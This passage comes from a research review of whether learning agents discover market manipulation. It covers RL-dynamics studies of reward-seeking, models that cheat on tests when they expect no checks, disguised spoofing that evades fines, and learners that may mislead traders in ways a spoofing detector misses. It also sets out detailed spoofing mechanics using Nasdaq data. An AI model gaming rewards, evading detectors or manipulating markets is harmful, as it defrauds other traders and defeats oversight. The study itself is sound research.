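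Small gains are also hard to detect when results are noisy. If a trick adds 4 to the average profit, but profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 100, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 10, which is too large to detect the gain reliably. After 2,500 runs the standard error is 2, and the learner has reasonable evidence that the trick works.

The learner also has to try the trick before it can learn that it works. Byrd's example of a spoof takes eight actions. A learner that picks at random from five actions at each step produces that exact sequence about once in 390,000 attempts. Real learners can often do better by finding the parts separately. They might first learn that prices rise after a large bid, and then that this is a good time to sell. The search is much harder if the parts earn nothing by themselves.

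### Which habits training spreads

Reinforcement learning repeats what was rewarded, so one can study it as biologists study natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track how common a trait becomes while a language model trains. Let *T* be the share of the model's attempts that show the trait. Let *s* be 1 for those attempts and 0 for the others, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of each attempt. The share then changes by

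Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

If 1% of attempts involve manipulation and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the share rises by half a percentage point. If only one attempt in 100,000 involves manipulation, the same update adds 0.0005 of a percentage point. If none do, the covariance is zero and manipulation cannot spread, however much reward it would earn.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how two models with the same rewards can end up with different solutions because they started from different points. Strategies that a model uses early receive more training and so improve further.

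A trait can also spread without contributing to success. One simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* keeps the reward for each action fixed and varies which actions carry the trait. The model's average reward improves in the same way each time, but the trait changes differently. Similarly, a trading program might learn to place and cancel large orders because it happened to do so in runs where it timed its sales well. This habit would look like spoofing, even if spoofing earned nothing in that market.

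Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this approach into a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, or working out what will earn a high score and then doing it.

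The reason is that spreading training over more environments leaves less practice for a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. With ten environments, it can practice such a trick at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can practice the trick at most ten times. In both cases, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere up to 10,000 times.

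An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, describes the competition in more detail. In each attempt, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on habits specific to the task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, each improves faster the more the model uses it, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts more successful and the habits don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves very fast.

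Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it starts with an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific habits do. The number of environments required grows as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold drop.

These results depend on assumptions that *Physics of RL* describes as strong and unrealistic. One is that a model that gets better at a task by habit gets no better at it when reasoning about reward. One commenter objected that the analysis ignores how hard each skill is to learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore mostly spread ordinary skills.

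An agent that seeks reward won't necessarily manipulate. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a programming model that could cheat by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. The model reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the task properly. The same model might cheat if it expected no one to check. When training favours reward-seeking, whether the agent manipulates therefore depends on what it believes about its graders, which a description of the environment doesn't include.

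Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking is. Meinke, who also worked on the Apollo framework, writes that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. A July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training sided more with their grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour about equally, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise.

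The evidence that training finds loopholes is stronger. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games, each with a different built-in flaw, and the models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to. The researchers put the flaws there deliberately, so the games support the fourth premise for tricks that are easy to find. They are weaker evidence that training would find an eight-step spoof that adds 2% to profit.

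### Penalties, starting points and opponents

A fine changes what a program learns only if the training objective includes it. Suppose a spoof gains 10, and the regulator catches 2% of spoofs and fines the firm 1,000 for each one it catches. The expected fine per spoof is 20, so the firm would prefer that its program never spoofed. But if the program trains in a simulator without a regulator, it will learn that spoofing gains 10.

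Adding the regulator to the simulator helps, but it also rewards the program for evading detection. If the program can reduce the chance of detection to 0.5% by varying the size and timing of its orders, the expected fine falls to 5 and the best policy is disguised spoofing. Fines rule out manipulation only if the expected fine exceeds the gain for every version of it the program could find, including versions the regulator has never seen.

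A model's starting habits can also keep it honest. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the reward when training moves the model far from where it started. Under the standard form of this penalty, if manipulation earns *g* more than honesty, the best policy satisfies

odds of manipulating = starting odds × exp(*g*/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting odds are one in a million and *g* is 1. With β = 0.1, the trained model manipulates about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it manipulates 99.8% of the time. A strong habit of honesty can therefore hold under one training setup and almost vanish under another that looks similar. If the starting odds were exactly zero, no reward could raise them, but language models rarely give any sentence a probability of exactly zero.

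Developers can also train good habits directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic conversations, then tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks outside the training data. The models outperformed comparison models on over 80% of them, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always erodes honesty. But a model that only seeks approval would also pass many such tests, so the results don't fully show how a model would behave if it thought nobody was checking.

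Other agents may adapt in ways that remove the opportunity to manipulate them, as the traders in one of Wang and colleagues' markets did when they all stopped reading the order book. But in Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model, the market makers take full account of possible manipulation, and every equilibrium still contains some. Manipulation can also stay profitable if others adapt slowly. If they need 100 rounds to notice a trick that earns 4 a round, an agent can keep earning 4 a round by switching to a new trick every 100 rounds.

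### The version that survives

A much weaker claim than the original one holds without any assumption about most goals. Let *V*\* be the score of the best policy and *V*ₕ the score of the best policy that never manipulates, with every penalty the optimizer faces included in both. If the optimizer's policy scores within ε of *V*\*, it must sometimes manipulate whenever

*V*\* − *V*ₕ > ε.

In Wang and colleagues' market with 28 traders, the profit was 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. If we take these as the best scores with and without manipulation, every honest policy falls at least 4.3 short of the best score. An optimizer that gets within 4 of the best score must therefore spoof, while one that gets within only 5 may not.

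Given a complete model of an environment and a goal, one can calculate the difference *V*\* − *V*ₕ and check the first two premises the same way. Whether the model matches the real environment is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to examine with order-book data from Nasdaq. The size of ε is also an empirical question. It depends on the algorithm, the amount of training and the starting point, and experiments with learning traders are the most direct way to estimate it. Forecasters who don't know the goal also need evidence about which goals developers will choose.

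The condition is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. An optimizer can learn to manipulate even if it falls well short of the best score or gains very little from manipulating. Training may find a crude manipulative trick before it finds an honest policy that scores as well, or the model may have tended to manipulate before training began.

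## A test that predicts spoofing from order-book data

In 2023, Cartea and colleagues derived a few inequalities that show when the best policy for a market maker on a stock exchange includes spoofing. Anyone with order-book data can check them. García Arenas revised the model and added conditions in a 2025 thesis. Spoofing was one of the actions the trader could choose in an earlier model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), but no single action in the new model is a spoof, so spoofing appears only if the optimization produces it.

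### The model

The market maker acts at regular intervals, say once a second. Its choice depends on two things. One is its inventory *q*, the number of shares it holds, which is negative if it has sold short. The other is the volume imbalance,

(bid volume − offer volume) / (bid volume + offer volume),

which counts only the shares at the best bid and the best offer. The book is *buy-heavy* if this is above ⅓, which means that the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best offer. It is *sell-heavy* below −⅓ and neutral in between. If the market maker can hold at most five shares, long or short, there are only 33 possible states.

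There are seven actions:

- a small buy order or a small sell order, for one share at the best price;
- a large buy order or a large sell order, also at the best price;
- a market order to buy or to sell one share;
- doing nothing.

Limit orders last for one step. One that trades earns half the spread, while a market order costs half the spread. After each step the market maker also pays a penalty of α*q*², where α measures its aversion to holding inventory. If the spread is ϑ and a buy order trades with probability *p*, its expected payoff in that step is

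*p*ϑ/2 − α[*p*(*q* + 1)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

The market maker maximises the discounted sum of these payoffs. The midpoint is equally likely to rise or fall, so the market maker gains nothing by forecasting it.

The probability that an order trades depends on the imbalance. For a sell order, it is *s*₊, *s*₀ or *s*₋ when the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy, respectively. For a buy order, it is *b*₊, *b*₀ or *b*₋ in the same three states.

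A large order has the same chance of trading as a small one, and at most one share of it trades. It differs only in its effect on the book. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next step with probability 1 − κ, and a large sell order makes it sell-heavy with the same probability. In the 2023 version κ is zero, so large orders always have this effect. After a small order, the book changes as it usually would.

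### From harmless actions to a spoof

Suppose the market maker holds two shares and the book is sell-heavy. It posts a large buy order, which turns the book buy-heavy, and then offers shares to the buyers this attracts. The two orders together are a spoof, though neither is one by itself. The thesis counts the sequence as manipulation whether or not any of the large order trades.

The trader can let the large order expire instead of cancelling it, because Nasdaq accepts orders with an expiry time. García Arenas argues that the American definition of spoofing, which refers to an intent to cancel, would miss such orders.

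### Four cutoffs and two inequalities

The first result describes the best action for a market maker that holds shares. It assumes that sell orders are most likely to trade in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, so *s*₋ < *s*₀ < *s*₊. Each state then has four cutoffs, α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ α₃, which divide the possible levels of inventory aversion:

| Inventory aversion | Best action |
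|---|---|
| Below α₀ | Small buy order |
| α₀ to α₁ | Large buy order |
| α₁ to α₂ | Large sell order |
| α₂ to α₃ | Small sell order |
| Above α₃ | Market order to sell |

Some of these ranges may be empty. A very averse market maker pays half the spread to sell a share immediately, while a very tolerant one will buy more if that earns half the spread. For a market maker with a short position, buying and selling swap places, and the assumption becomes *b*₋ > *b*₀ > *b*₊.

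The best policy spoofs if the same α falls in the large-buy range now and in one of the two sell-order ranges once the book is buy-heavy. The cutoffs are hard to compute, but Cartea and colleagues proved that such an α exists if both orderings hold and

*b*₊ < *s*₊ and *s*₋ < *b*₋.

The first inequality means that in a buy-heavy book a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order, so the market maker has a reason to finish the spoof by selling. The second means that in a sell-heavy book a buy order is more likely to trade, so the market maker has a reason to start by buying. Spoofing is then optimal for some range of α when the market maker holds shares in a sell-heavy book or is short in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, spoofing is optimal from one of the two positions, long or short.

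The thesis also requires that a large order tilt the book more reliably than ordinary trading does, and that *s*₊ and *b*₋ be fairly close. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they don't specify which values of α lead to spoofing.

### Six Nasdaq stocks

The researchers checked the conditions on Nasdaq data from April 2023, leaving out the first and last 15 minutes of each day. Buy market orders for Apple arrived at a rate of 0.525 per second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 when it was sell-heavy. Sell market orders showed the reverse pattern, at 0.058 per second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.606 when it was sell-heavy.

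To estimate the chance of trading, they added imaginary one-share orders to the back of the recorded queues and checked whether each would have traded in time. These are the results for one second:

| Stock | Sell order, sell-heavy book | Sell order, buy-heavy book | Buy order, sell-heavy book | Buy order, buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10.5% | 19.1% | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| Amazon | 10.1% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
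| Cisco | 0.9% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Intel | 1.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.3% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Tesla | 26.2% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 26.6% |

Both inequalities held for all six stocks at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The orderings also held, except that at one second a buy order for Tesla was 0.01 percentage points more likely to trade in a buy-heavy book than in a neutral one, a difference too small to matter. The requirement that *s*₊ and *b*₋ be close failed once, for Microsoft at half a second, so the theorem in the thesis doesn't cover that case.

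Stocks differ widely in how reliably a large order must tilt the book. At one-second intervals, the theorem requires the order to tilt it more than 60% of the time for Apple and more than 94% for Cisco, whose book rarely swings from one side to the other by itself.

### Apple at one-second intervals

If α is close to zero and large orders always tilt the book, the best policy for Apple stock is to place a large buy order whenever the book is sell-heavy and a large sell order whenever it is buy-heavy. The two alternate because each order tilts the book toward its own side. The buy orders trade 21.96% of the time and the sell orders 19.10%, so the market maker averages 0.205 trades per second, earning half the spread on each.

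An honest market maker that never posts large orders can also choose whichever side is likelier to trade, but it has to take the book as it comes. From the published transition rates, Apple's book is sell-heavy 28.8% of the time, neutral 41.6% and buy-heavy 29.6%. The better side in a neutral book trades only 14.99% of the time, so the honest average is

0.288 × 0.2196 + 0.416 × 0.1499 + 0.296 × 0.1910 ≈ 0.182.

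Spoofing therefore earns about 13% more. An optimizer must use large orders to get within 10% of the best score, but it can get within 12% without them. Half of Apple's average spread is about 0.58 cents, so the advantage is worth about 49 cents an hour to a market maker that trades one share at a time. If large orders tilt the book only 60% of the time, the advantage falls to about 6%.

Now suppose α matters, and the market maker holds one share in a sell-heavy book. If *h* is half the spread and we count only the next step, a large buy order is worth 0.220*h* − 1.659α and a small sell order is worth 0.105*h* − 0.895α. Buying is better if α is below 0.15*h*. If the market maker already holds four shares, buying is better only if α is below 0.04*h*. Later payoffs move these thresholds, because the tilt makes the next sale easier but an extra share incurs a penalty for as long as the market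 maker holds it.

### Risk tolerance and the spread

More tolerant market makers spoof more because they face a smaller penalty if a share of the large buy order trades and leaves them further from zero inventory. Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing disappears when α is high enough, and gave a formula for a sufficient level. For a market maker with one share of Apple in a sell-heavy book, that level is 6.6 times the spread. But they note that α must in practice be far smaller than the spread, or the market maker would not want to make markets at all. The formula therefore can't rule out spoofing by any realistic market maker.

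A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, and at a spread of zero the best policy includes no spoofing, because limit orders then have no advantage over market orders. This is the same result as the one about tolerance, because only the ratio of α to the spread affects the best policy. Halving the spread therefore has the same effect as doubling α, as long as the chances of trading stay the same. The spread on Cisco and Intel already averages 1.005 ticks, so it can hardly narrow further unless the exchange allows a smaller tick, which would probably change the chances of trading too.

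García Arenas also solved several variants by computer. Manipulation remained optimal in some states when trading stopped after 30 steps, when the price had a trend, when the market maker could choose among three price levels, and when two shares of the large order could trade.

### Two learners in one market

In another experiment, two market makers traded in the same simulated book, one with an α ten times the other's. Neither could see the other's inventory, and large orders on opposite sides cancelled out. The researchers first computed each policy as if the other market maker didn't exist. Starting from these policies, the two then learned together by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, until neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

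Two market makers started with four shares each in a test on Cisco data at one-second intervals. Using their precomputed policies, they averaged 14.7 and 12.6 manipulative sequences in 50 steps. After they had learned together, the averages were 0 and 13. The first no longer initiated spoofs and instead sold into the tilt that the second created. Cartea and colleagues call this coordination.

The word may be too strong. Total manipulation fell by half in this case, and the experiment counted sequences rather than profits, so it doesn't show that the pair did better at other traders' expense. The first learner may only have found that its own large orders added nothing when the other learner was already skewing the order book.

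The comparison with a market maker trading alone is also hard to use, because its published figures seem to be in the wrong columns. A lone market maker that starts with four shares of Amazon should have a single average, but the one-second results list it as 14.78 in one place and 18.52 in another.

### How far "any algorithm" reaches

In slides from a talk on *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) state that the results apply to any generic learning algorithm. They assume that the algorithm finds the best *stationary* policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, so the algorithm spoofs if that policy does.

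The assumption is reasonable with 33 states, since standard methods are proven to find the best policy given enough experience. Real trading programs are more complicated. García Arenas cites a survey by the Dutch markets regulator in which firms' algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 features, and volume imbalance was one of the most important. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the guarantee also fails when several algorithms learn at once. But this spoof is easy to find by chance. A learner that picks among the seven actions at random will place a large buy order and then a sell order in about one of every 25 pairs of actions.

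The model's assumption about how other traders would respond is more doubtful. The data come from ordinary trading, where a book can be buy-heavy because few shares are on offer. With 600 shares bid for and 200 offered, a new sell order waits behind only 200. A spoofer facing 600 shares on each side can make the book equally lopsided by adding 1,200 to the bid, but its sell order waits behind 600. The estimates in the table therefore probably overstate what a spoofer would gain.

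Microsoft's figures also support this. Multiplying the arrival rate of buy market orders by their average size gives about 9.5 shares per second in a buy-heavy book and 21.4 in a sell-heavy one. A sell order was still more likely to trade in the buy-heavy book, probably because its queue was shorter. Tesla shows the same pattern. For Apple, the volumes are 32.7 and 8.7 shares per second, so buyers do become more active when the book is buy-heavy, though the same good news may have prompted both the bids and the market orders.

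The tilt must also outlast the order that caused it, since the large order expires before the sell order goes in. When Apple's book is buy-heavy in ordinary trading, it is still buy-heavy a second later only 43% of the time, well below the 60% that the theorem requires. The researchers respond that other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side, but they did not measure how often this happens after a single large order. A real spoofer can avoid the problem by leaving the large order standing while the small one trades, as Coscia did. The model doesn't allow this because the market maker can post only one order at a time, so in this respect spoofing is harder in the model than in real markets.

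The model also understates the risk of placing large orders. With average queues, a trader needs to add more than 600 shares to make Apple's book buy-heavy and about 2,000 to do the same for Cisco's. A burst of selling could fill hundreds of those shares, but the model allows only one to be filled, or two in the extended version.

The model also has no fines. The policy in the Apple example posts a large order every second and gains about 0.014 cents from each, so an expected penalty slightly larger than that per order would make honest trading better. A market maker that sold a hundred shares at a time might gain a hundred times as much per spoof, but it would also give the regulator 3,600 suspicious orders an hour to examine.

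Other traders would adapt too, but the model holds their responses to the order book fixed. If one firm tilted the book every second, they might stop using it, as many of Wang and colleagues' simulated traders did. García Arenas accepts that others may adapt and notes that one can recheck the conditions with the new probabilities. That would show whether spoofing is still profitable after the change, but a forecaster wants to know beforehand.

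The two main inequalities held in all 18 combinations of stock and interval, so they don't help a regulator decide which of these markets to watch. The probabilities behind the inequalities may be more useful, and García Arenas suggests monitoring them across exchanges. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses more detailed data, from cryptocurrency exchanges, to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. The most direct method would be to post large orders at random times and record how others respond, but on a real exchange that might itself count as spoofing.

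## What trading agents learned in simulated markets

Cartea and colleagues' inequalities show when the best policy includes spoofing, but only experiments can show whether a learner finds that policy. Whether it does depends heavily on how much of the manipulation the researchers build in. In 2015, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave their agent nine actions: four honest trades, the same four with a spoof attached, and doing nothing. The agent could learn when to spoof without having to learn how. Gu and colleagues likewise built the spoof order into their experiment. Other agents have had to assemble the manipulation from ordinary trades.

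### A round trip in 21 steps

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested a learning agent in a market where theory guarantees a profitable round trip. The agent trades one asset for 21 steps and must hold none of it at the start and end. Buying *v* units in a step raises the price permanently by θ*v*ᵟ, and the agent pays κ*v* per unit above the price at the start of that step. Sales have the opposite effects. With δ set to 0.1, buying ten units moves the price only 1.26 times as far as buying one, compared with 3.16 times under a square-root rule.

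The price has no drift and the agent has no private information, so any positive expected profit is price manipulation in the technical sense.

Suppose the agent buys *v* units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all of them in the last. Its expected profit is

210θ*v*¹⁺ᵟ − 420κ*v*².

The first term is the gain from the price rise, and the second is the temporary cost, which comes mostly from the large final sale. With the researchers' values of θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the plan makes money if *v* is below 0.137. It earns the most, about 0.0005, when *v* is 0.07. Spreading the sale over the last three steps costs less, which raises the best expected profit to about 0.001. If δ were 1, every round trip would lose money, as Huberman and Stanzl's theorem implies.

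The learner had none of this information. Its only inputs were its holding, the step number and the price, and it trained for 500 episodes. One neural network set how much to trade, and another estimated the resulting reward. The researchers compared the learner with a model-based trader that was given the form of the impact rule but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They also computed two benchmarks with full information: the best plan with only one buying speed and one selling speed, and the best plan a general numerical optimizer could find.

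They then tested each method on 1,000 new simulations. These are the results at a volatility of 0.003 per step, with profits in units of 0.0001:

| Method | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, 500 episodes | 5 | 77 | *t* = 2.34 |
| Best two-speed plan | 14 | 257 | *t* = 1.75 |
| General optimizer | 25 | 501 | *t* = 1.58 |
| Estimated model, 5,000 orders | 1 | 561 | In 5% of repetitions |
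| Estimated model, 500 orders | −2,562 | 1,978 | In 34% of repetitions |

The learner made a significant profit, but only a fifth as much as the general optimizer. Its advantage was that its results varied little. The optimizer maximised average profit and ignored risk, so it is at a disadvantage in a test that divides average profit by how much profit varies. Halving every trade in the best two-speed plan would lower its expected profit by about 27% and halve its standard deviation.

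The comparison with the estimated model is less impressive than it looks, because the estimation used only the starting, final and average price of each order. In this market, the execution price minus the price just before the trade is exactly κ*v*, so anyone who looked at individual trades would know κ after the first one. With 5,000 orders, the model-based trader's profit was significant in 5% of repetitions, which is what chance alone would produce. The heavy losses with 500 orders probably come from estimates of κ that were far too low, which would make the trader underestimate the cost of large trades.

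At a volatility of 0.0168, a value based on Microsoft's share price, no method made a statistically significant profit. Manipulation could still be profitable on average, because expected profit in this market doesn't depend on volatility. The learner may have found a manipulative policy, since the standard deviation of its results rises in proportion to volatility, as it would if the learner traded the same amounts in every market. If so, its results were too noisy for the test to detect the profit.

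### How much the learner discovered

The learner bought steadily for 20 steps, and the rules forced it to sell everything at the end. These trades look like a deliberate pump and dump, but the learner had to find only the slow buying. The round trip is profitable because a fast sale follows the slow buying, and the rules imposed that sale.

The published reward also raises doubts about why the learner bought first. Buying costs cash, so a reward equal to the cash flow would be −*Sv* − κ*v*², where *S* is the price. The published formula is *Sv* − κ*v*², which rewards the agent for buying. Tsaknaki and colleagues explain the direction of trading the same way, showing that a purchase maximises the single-step reward. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the learner sold first. Purchases and sales have equal impact in this market, so both directions are equally profitable, and the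 learner didn't need to look ahead to choose one.

The published training procedure uses the price just before each trade. Over a round trip, its rewards add up to the negative of the cash profit, minus twice the temporary costs. An agent that weighted every step equally would score higher by not trading than by trading at a profit. Since the learner did make money, either the forced sale counted for less in training than the earlier purchases, or the program differs from the formula. The version with the reversed sign is better evidence because its reward matches the cash flow. That learner also traded mostly in one direction and at about the same rate.

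The learner did find a profitable size. It could trade up to 15 units per step, and steady buying makes money only below 0.137 units per step, less than 1% of that range. So the experiment shows discovery in a limited sense, because the environment supplied the outline of the manipulation and the learner found the right scale. It would be useful to train the same learner with δ = 1, where every round trip loses money. If it still bought steadily, its profit in the original market would be due more to the reward and the forced sale than to any discovery.

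### A longer cycle

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained an agent to trade for 2,000 simulated days against 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices have risen. Each day the agent chooses how much to buy and how much to sell. It can do both at once (a wash trade), which pushes the price up in this simulation. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the agent's neural network and shifted it towards the variants with the highest final return.

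The agent learned a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, bought and sold simultaneously for 38, sold for 130 and then waited for about 28. Its average return over the 2,000 days was 37.7%. The agent did not depend on wash trades, although it could make them. When the researchers removed the effect of wash trades on the price, the trained agent's return rose from 36.7% to 39.7%.

Theory predicts some manipulation here, because price impact follows a square root and many of the other traders follow trends. But concave permanent impact favours buying slowly and selling quickly, and this agent did the opposite, taking five times as long to sell as to buy. This may be because the price in this market drifts back towards a fixed value, so the impact of each sale partly fades before the next.

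The title's claim about square-root impact comes from simplified equations in which the trader steers towards a target holding. In those equations, cycles sustain themselves under square-root impact but not under linear impact. This result doesn't settle whether manipulation is profitable, since agents with slightly too little capital for lasting cycles still made money. Zhou and colleagues are also inconsistent about the linear case, writing in the abstract that linear impact makes the market of small investors stable and in the main text that it can make that market unstable. To show that a learner would stop manipulating under linear impact, one would have to retrain it in such a market.

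### Learning to spoof

Byrd's 2022 experiment is about misleading orders rather than trades. The simulated market has 1,000 traders who ignore the order book and ten fast traders who use it to predict short-term price movements. Before any training, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and found that it made money in this market.

The learner, which used Q-learning, then replaced this program. It received the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it held stock and whether it had unfilled orders. It had six actions: buy immediately, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel all orders, replace its bids with new ones, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small penalty for every request it sent to the exchange.

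After ten simulated days of training, the learning agent earned an average of $61,764 to $120,997 a day at five of the six order sizes Byrd tried, and $23,644 at the smallest. A learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned $405.

To check whether the learner was spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise the behaviour from a trader's last 20 actions. On new examples from the hand-written spoofer, this detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unrestricted learner scored 0.755 on average and the restricted learner scored 0.

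The learner's profit came from the traders who read the order book, but it was only a small fraction of their losses. Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders of each kind gives a total loss of about $4.6 million a day for the ten book readers at an order size of 1,250. The learner earned $119,480, less than 3% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the book, because the misled readers traded with them at bad prices.

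Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. *Reward shaping* multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a sale with a score of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its reward. *Action reranking* adds each possible next action to the recent history, scores the result with the detector, and makes actions with high scores less likely, without changing the reward.

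| Learner | Detector score | Learner's daily profit | Average daily result of a book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| With reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| With action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column leaves out the book reader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately. The unrestricted learner's profits are for the largest order size, while its detector score is averaged over all sizes.

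Both methods cut the detector's score by at least 90% and left about a third of the profit. They also eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when spoof orders traded by accident.

Byrd concludes that these agents learned not to spoof, but they may have found ways to mislead the book readers that didn't resemble the spoofer on which Byrd trained the detector. The book readers lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided learners as to the restricted one. Some of this may come from honest bids, which the restricted learner could not place. But the detector distinguishes actions only by whether they are orders or cancellations and whether they are on the buying or selling side. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

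Another weakness of reward shaping is that it never makes a profitable spoof worse than doing nothing. If spoofing earns $61,764 a day and honest trading earns $405, the detector's score must exceed 0.993 before the shaped reward for spoofing falls below the reward for honest trading.

### Whether the training data respond

An agent can't learn how its trades affect prices if the prices in its training data don't react to them. Mizuta demonstrated this in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) by running the same search twice. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, looked for the most profitable list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. In one version, 900 simulated traders reacted to the agent's trades. In the other, prices followed a fixed path whatever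 the agent did, as in *backtesting*, where developers test a strategy on historical prices.

When the traders could react, the agent bought heavily at the start. Many of the traders expected past rises to continue, so the price kept rising after the agent slowed its purchases, and the agent then sold to them at the higher price. When prices couldn't react, it mostly invested in the ordinary way, buying while the price was below the asset's fixed value.

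Ohashi's work on trend followers would have predicted this difference. Mizuta's traders followed trends strongly, since they could give past price changes a weight of up to 100 but the asset's value a weight of at most 1. The agent also had an unusually easy task. Each of the 15 million runs used the same random numbers, so the agent was learning a list of moves for that one market rather than a policy for new situations. Mizuta carried out the whole search only once, which shows that such a discovery can happen but not how often.

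*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) uses a simulation that replays recorded Nasdaq orders alongside one simulated trader. The recorded orders are fixed, but the simulated trader buys or sells according to the mood of social media posts. A learning agent chooses two numbers about every 30 seconds. One sets how many shares to trade, and the other sets the tone of a post that a language model writes and adds to the feed. The agent is not told what either number does.

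When its posts reached the feed, the agent's average daily profit across nine stocks rose from about $533 to $803. Byrd concludes that it learned to steer the other trader with its posts, but the evidence is thin. The other trader lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so almost all of the extra $270 must have come from the recorded orders. The posts could still have caused the gain if the other trader's purchases and sales moved prices in the agent's favour. But daily profits varied so much that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, if we treat the trials as independent. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the agent had trained on. Without posts, the agent had averaged only about $20 on later data from the same day.

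*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a trader with outside holdings whose value depends on a benchmark calculated from market transactions. The other traders follow simple rules and have no stake in the benchmark. Whether the manipulator used simple rules or deep reinforcement learning, it did worse in the market but more than made up for this with gains on its outside holdings.

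The theory of outside positions predicts this result. The researchers had given the manipulator its holdings, so it had to learn how to move the benchmark but not that such holdings were worth acquiring. Its gain on those holdings exceeded the total loss of everyone in the market, and whoever held the other side of the positions paid for that gain.

### From available to learned

The number of trials a learner needs to recognise a profitable strategy grows with the square of the noise. It would take about 950 test runs at a volatility of 0.003, and about 30,000 at 0.0168, for a profit as small as that of Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner to be two standard errors above zero. A firm that experimented on a real exchange would have to pay for each trial. In a simulator, developers can repeat the same random numbers, as Mizuta did, so that any change in profit must come from the agent's own actions.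 Volatility may therefore protect a market against agents that learn by trading in it, but not against agents already trained in a simulator.

Restricting an agent's actions is the surest protection against manipulation, as Byrd's $405 learner shows, but honest market makers also need to post and cancel orders. How designers define actions also affects how hard a manipulation is to find. Byrd's learner could cancel and replace its bids in a single action, so a spoof took fewer steps. With at most seven yes-or-no questions and six actions, it had no more than 768 values to learn.

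Mizuta's search space was far larger, with more than 10³⁸¹ possible lists of actions. The algorithm tried only 15 million of them and still found a pump and dump, probably because it could improve a little at a time. A few more purchases before the rise, or a few more sales near the top, each add some profit. If a learner fails to find a manipulation whose parts earn nothing by themselves, that is only weak evidence that a longer or better search would also fail.

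Backtesting on recorded prices keeps an agent from learning its own price impact, but this protection ends if the agent keeps learning in live trading. An agent can learn to manipulate in a simulator with reactive traders, but only against the traders the designers programmed. In almost all of these experiments, those traders followed fixed rules and never learned from their losses. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that in simulations with several learners, reinforcement learning algorithms found ways to collude with each other and even to manipulate prices. Byrd suggests replacing the trader who follows social media with one that also learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before traders start to ignore the feed.

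## What language-model agents do when manipulation pays

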